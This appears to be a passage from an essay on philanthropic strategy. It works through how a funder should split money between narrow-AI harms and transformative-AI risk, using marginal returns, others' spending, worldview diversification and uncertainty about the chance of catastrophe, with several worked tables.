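A single funder should divide its money differently, because other people have already spent some. Suppose they have spent 60 units on narrow systems and 20 on transformative AI. The next unit does nine times as much good in transformative AI, since 3/20 is nine times 1/60. A funder with 20 units should therefore put all of them there, which raises the total for transformative AI to only 40, still far below 75.

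Reversing the existing spending changes the advice, though less than one might expect:

| Others spend on narrow systems | Others spend on transformative AI | Best use of 20 more units |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | All 20 to transformative AI |
| 20 | 60 | 5 to narrow systems, 15 to transformative AI |
| 5 | 75 | All 20 to narrow systems |

Spending of 20 on narrow systems and 60 on transformative AI already matches the stakes, so the funder should keep the same proportions. It should give everything to narrow systems only if others have neglected them more severely. All three funders agree about the stakes, and their situations differ only in what other people are doing.

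Philanthropists probably already spend many times more on AI safety than on the harms of narrow AI. If the target ratio is 3 to 1, a foundation that considered only other foundations' spending should favour narrow systems. Government and company spending could change that answer, but nobody has a reliable total for it. Funders also need to share their plans so that they don't overcorrect. If ten funders with 20 units each responded to the first row of the table at once, they would bring the totals to 220 and 60 instead of the correct 210 and 70.

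A shared measure is worth funding when its marginal returns against the two kinds of harm add up to more than the return on the best specialised work. Suppose an audit office is 60% as effective against each kind of harm as specialised work would be. At the 75–25 split, a unit spent on the office returns 0.6 × 0.04 on each side, or 0.048 in total, compared with 0.04 for specialised work. But if others spend 60 units on narrow systems and 20 on transformative AI, the office returns only 0.10, compared with 0.15 for specialised work on transformative AI. Shared measures are therefore most attractive when spending is already close to the split that makes marginal returns equal.

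The 75–25 split depends on returns being logarithmic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, guessed that in fields such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If every tenfold increase in funding doubled the good done, a stakes ratio of 3 to 1 would justify a split of about 83 to 17. If returns never diminished, all 100 units should go to transformative AI. A field may also need a minimum amount before it achieves anything. For example, a lone inspector with no legal powers can't audit anyone. In that case, half-funding two programmes could be worse than fully funding either one.

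### When people disagree about the stakes

Suppose half of a foundation's board thinks the stakes ratio is 0.5 and the other half thinks it is 5.5. In the running example, these ratios correspond to p values of about 0.8% and 9.2%. The foundation has 100 units and considers both views equally likely.

One rule is to maximise expected value. The two possible ratios, 0.5 and 5.5, average 3, so the foundation should spend 75 units on transformative AI, as it would if it knew the ratio was 3.

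Another rule is to give each view half the budget. Members who think the ratio is 0.5 would spend a third of their 50 units, or about 17, on transformative AI. Members who think it is 5.5 would spend 85% of theirs, or about 42. Together, they would put about 59% of the budget into transformative AI.

The rules differ greatly in how they spread the cost of being wrong. In the table, waste is the part of the budget that the foundation could have lost and still done as much good, if it had divided the rest in the best way.

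| Rule | Share to transformative AI | Waste if the ratio is 0.5 | Waste if the ratio is 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 75% | 32% | 3% |
| Half the budget for each view | 59% | 12% | 14% |

Maximising expected value means accepting a lot of waste if the lower ratio is right, because less is at stake in that case. Averaged over both possibilities, choosing a 59% share instead of 75% loses as much good as cutting the budget by about 5.5%. That is a modest loss to accept for a division that neither half of the board thinks wastes more than a seventh of the foundation's money.

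The loss would grow if members acted strategically. If each half of the board knew what the other would do, those who thought transformative AI was getting too much would put all 50 of their units into narrow systems. The others would put all 50 of theirs into transformative AI, and its share would fall to 50%.

### The case for worldview diversification

Giving each view its own share resembles a practice called worldview diversification. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview can combine beliefs about facts, morals and how to deal with uncertainty. He recommended that funders put significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview they find highly plausible.

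Part of Karnofsky's case relies on diminishing returns and is consistent with maximising expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a grant to one of them does 5 units of good while the same grant to any of the others does 1. Funding all ten does 14 units of good. If ten times as much money does only twice as much good, giving it all to the best one does 10. Concentrating the money would do more good only if a grant to the best worldview did more than nine times as much good as a grant to any of the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, which is what many longtermists believe about existential risk.

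His other main argument treats worldviews as people with different values. If they could bargain before learning which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever got most of the money would fund everyone's best projects before spending more on her own cause. With Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would still achieve half as much for her cause with a tenth of the money, and everyone else would gain enormously.

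Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, puts more weight on the idea that some values can't be compared. For example, a person who values relationships and duties between people alive today may not share any unit of value with someone who adds up welfare over millions of years. Coefficient Giving therefore allocates money across worldviews mainly by how credible it finds each, and admits that it will not maximise its impact by any single standard. None of its four worldviews is specifically about narrow AI, but the same reasoning could apply to a foundation that funds work on both welfare algorithms and AI takeover.

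It also acknowledges the best reason against diversifying. Investors diversify partly because losing everything would ruin them, but a philanthropist faces nothing like bankruptcy when a project fails. A philanthropist who aims to help others as much as possible should therefore accept more risk than an investor would.

Sempere (2023) objects to fixed shares in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, arguing that giving each cause a set amount of money every year implies inconsistent values. Suppose the foundation spends 59 units on transformative AI and 41 on narrow systems. With logarithmic returns, that split is best only if the stakes ratio is 59/41, or about 1.4. The next year, another donor gives 40 units to narrow systems and the foundation keeps its split. That split is now best only if the ratio is 59/81, or about 0.7, even though the board's views have not changed.

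Inconsistency of this kind can leave every worldview worse off. Suppose each unit spent on narrow systems does 3 units of good this year, while parliament is drafting a welfare law, and 1 next year, while each unit spent on transformative AI does 1 this year and 3 next year. If each side gets 50 units each year, each achieves 200 units of good over the two years. If the narrow-systems side instead gets all 100 units this year and the other side gets all 100 next year, each achieves 300. Sempere thinks trades like this could probably fix the flaw, but finding them would require more work on comparing the causes, which is a problem for a funder that diversified because it thought it couldn't compare them.

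The philosopher Gustafsson found a related problem in My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true. Over a series of choices, the rule can lead someone to do things that are worse than the alternative according to every theory she takes seriously. Several other rules that avoid comparing value between theories have the same defect.

The result of maximising expected value depends on which problem the funder uses as the unit. If transformative AI matters either 0.5 or 5.5 times as much as narrow systems, then narrow systems matter either 2 or 0.18 times as much as transformative AI. The average of 2 and 0.18 is 1.09, which gives transformative AI 48% of the budget, instead of the 75% that comes from averaging 0.5 and 5.5. Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* describes the same paradox in comparisons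 between animals with small and large brains, and treats it as unresolvable when the uncertainty is moral.

The foundation can usually resolve a disagreement about facts. Suppose both halves of the board agree that narrow systems cause 10 units of harm a year and disagree only about p, so that one half puts the expected loss from transformative AI at 5 units and the other at 55. The average is 30, so 75% of the budget should go to transformative AI. But if they disagree about whether future generations count, there is no neutral unit for comparing the harms. The foundation should average its estimates of p, keep separate shares only for disagreements about values, and give the two sides some way to trade.

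A shortcut attributed to Daniel Kokotajlo in a forum discussion, *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying w declining marginal*, is to divide money in proportion to each project's chance of turning out to be the best. It assumes that returns are logarithmic and that most of the good will come from the best project. Here it would give transformative AI 50%, because each side is equally likely to be right. That is too low if the disagreement is about p, since transformative AI would win by 5.5 to 1 and narrow systems by only 2 to 1. The shortcut works better when each project would matter about equally if it turned out to be the best.

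### Why individuals should specialise

A society that should spend 75% of its money on transformative AI doesn't need everyone to spend 75% of their time on it. One person's work is too small to change the marginal returns much, and most people are far better at one kind of work than the other.

Suppose an auditor could do 10 units of work a year on narrow systems or 2 on transformative AI, while a machine-learning researcher could do 4 or 12. If each divided her time equally, together they would do 7 units on each problem. If each worked only on the problem she was better at, they would do 10 units on narrow systems and 12 on transformative AI.

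Specialising can help even if the researcher is better at both. Suppose she could do 12 units of either kind of work. If both women divided their time equally, they would do 11 units on narrow systems and 7 on transformative AI. If the auditor worked only on narrow systems, and the researcher spent a twelfth of her time helping her and the rest on transformative AI, they would do 11 units on each.

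How neglected an area is can matter more than a person's skill in it. The auditor is five times as productive on narrow systems as on transformative AI. If others spend 60 units on narrow systems and 20 on transformative AI, equally skilled work on transformative AI is worth nine times as much, so she should switch. Once the funder in the earlier example has added its 20 units to transformative AI, equally skilled work there is worth only 4.5 times as much, so she should stay where she is. At the ideal split, equally skilled work is worth the same in both areas, and she should choose by skill alone.

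Similar reasoning applies to small donors. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for them to focus on one area, while its own grants are large enough to run into diminishing returns. Small donors will rarely have enough money to fund all the best opportunities in a field, and learning to recognise good projects takes more time in two fields than in one. They could choose the more neglected field or the one they understand better.

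Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that specialisation lets separate research communities pursue independent ideas without diluting them, but that problems belonging to both may get no attention. Each field may also rediscover methods the other already has. A funder can reduce this neglect and duplication by paying a few people to work across both fields, without requiring every auditor to study superintelligence control.

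### The disputed stakes ratio

The method gives precise answers only because the stakes ratio is precise, and that is the number people disagree about most. If everything else in the running example stays the same, changing p alone moves the split almost from one extreme to the other:

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Stakes ratio | Share to transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 38% |
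| 5% | 3 | 75% |
| 20% | 12 | 92% |
| Near 100% | 60 | 98% |

The split also depends on the share of the loss that extra spending can prevent. If p is 5% but extra spending prevents only a tenth as large a share of the loss from transformative AI as from narrow systems, the ratio falls from 3 to 0.3, and transformative AI should get 23% of the total.

Some critics reject calculations of this kind. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against seemingly precise claims about catastrophe and recommends examining how one could actually happen. It argues that most new risks will probably resemble old ones and have less sweeping remedies than either side supposes. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. Both objections are partly right. A funder shouldn't trust the second digit of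 p, but can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate it, because any division of the budget implies a stakes ratio. With logarithmic returns, a foundation that spends nothing on transformative AI is acting as if the ratio were zero.

Sætra and Danaher acknowledge the deeper objection that measuring risks is itself political, because choosing what to measure favours some people's concerns. A funder can respond by publishing its estimates and letting the people affected challenge them. That won't satisfy critics who think talk of existential risk serves a harmful ideology, or those who think rights violations should never enter such a calculation. Stopping an unlawful system and compensating its victims is an obligation, so a funder should set aside money for it before dividing the rest of the budget.

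Moderate mistakes about the ratio waste little money. If the foundation splits its money 75–25 on the assumption that the ratio is 3, it wastes about 5% of its budget if the true ratio is 1.5 and about 3% if it is 6. Tenfold mistakes waste much more, 45% if the true ratio is 0.3 and 17% if it is 30. The foundation should therefore spend little effort on deciding between 3 and 4, and much more on finding out whether safety grants lower p at all.
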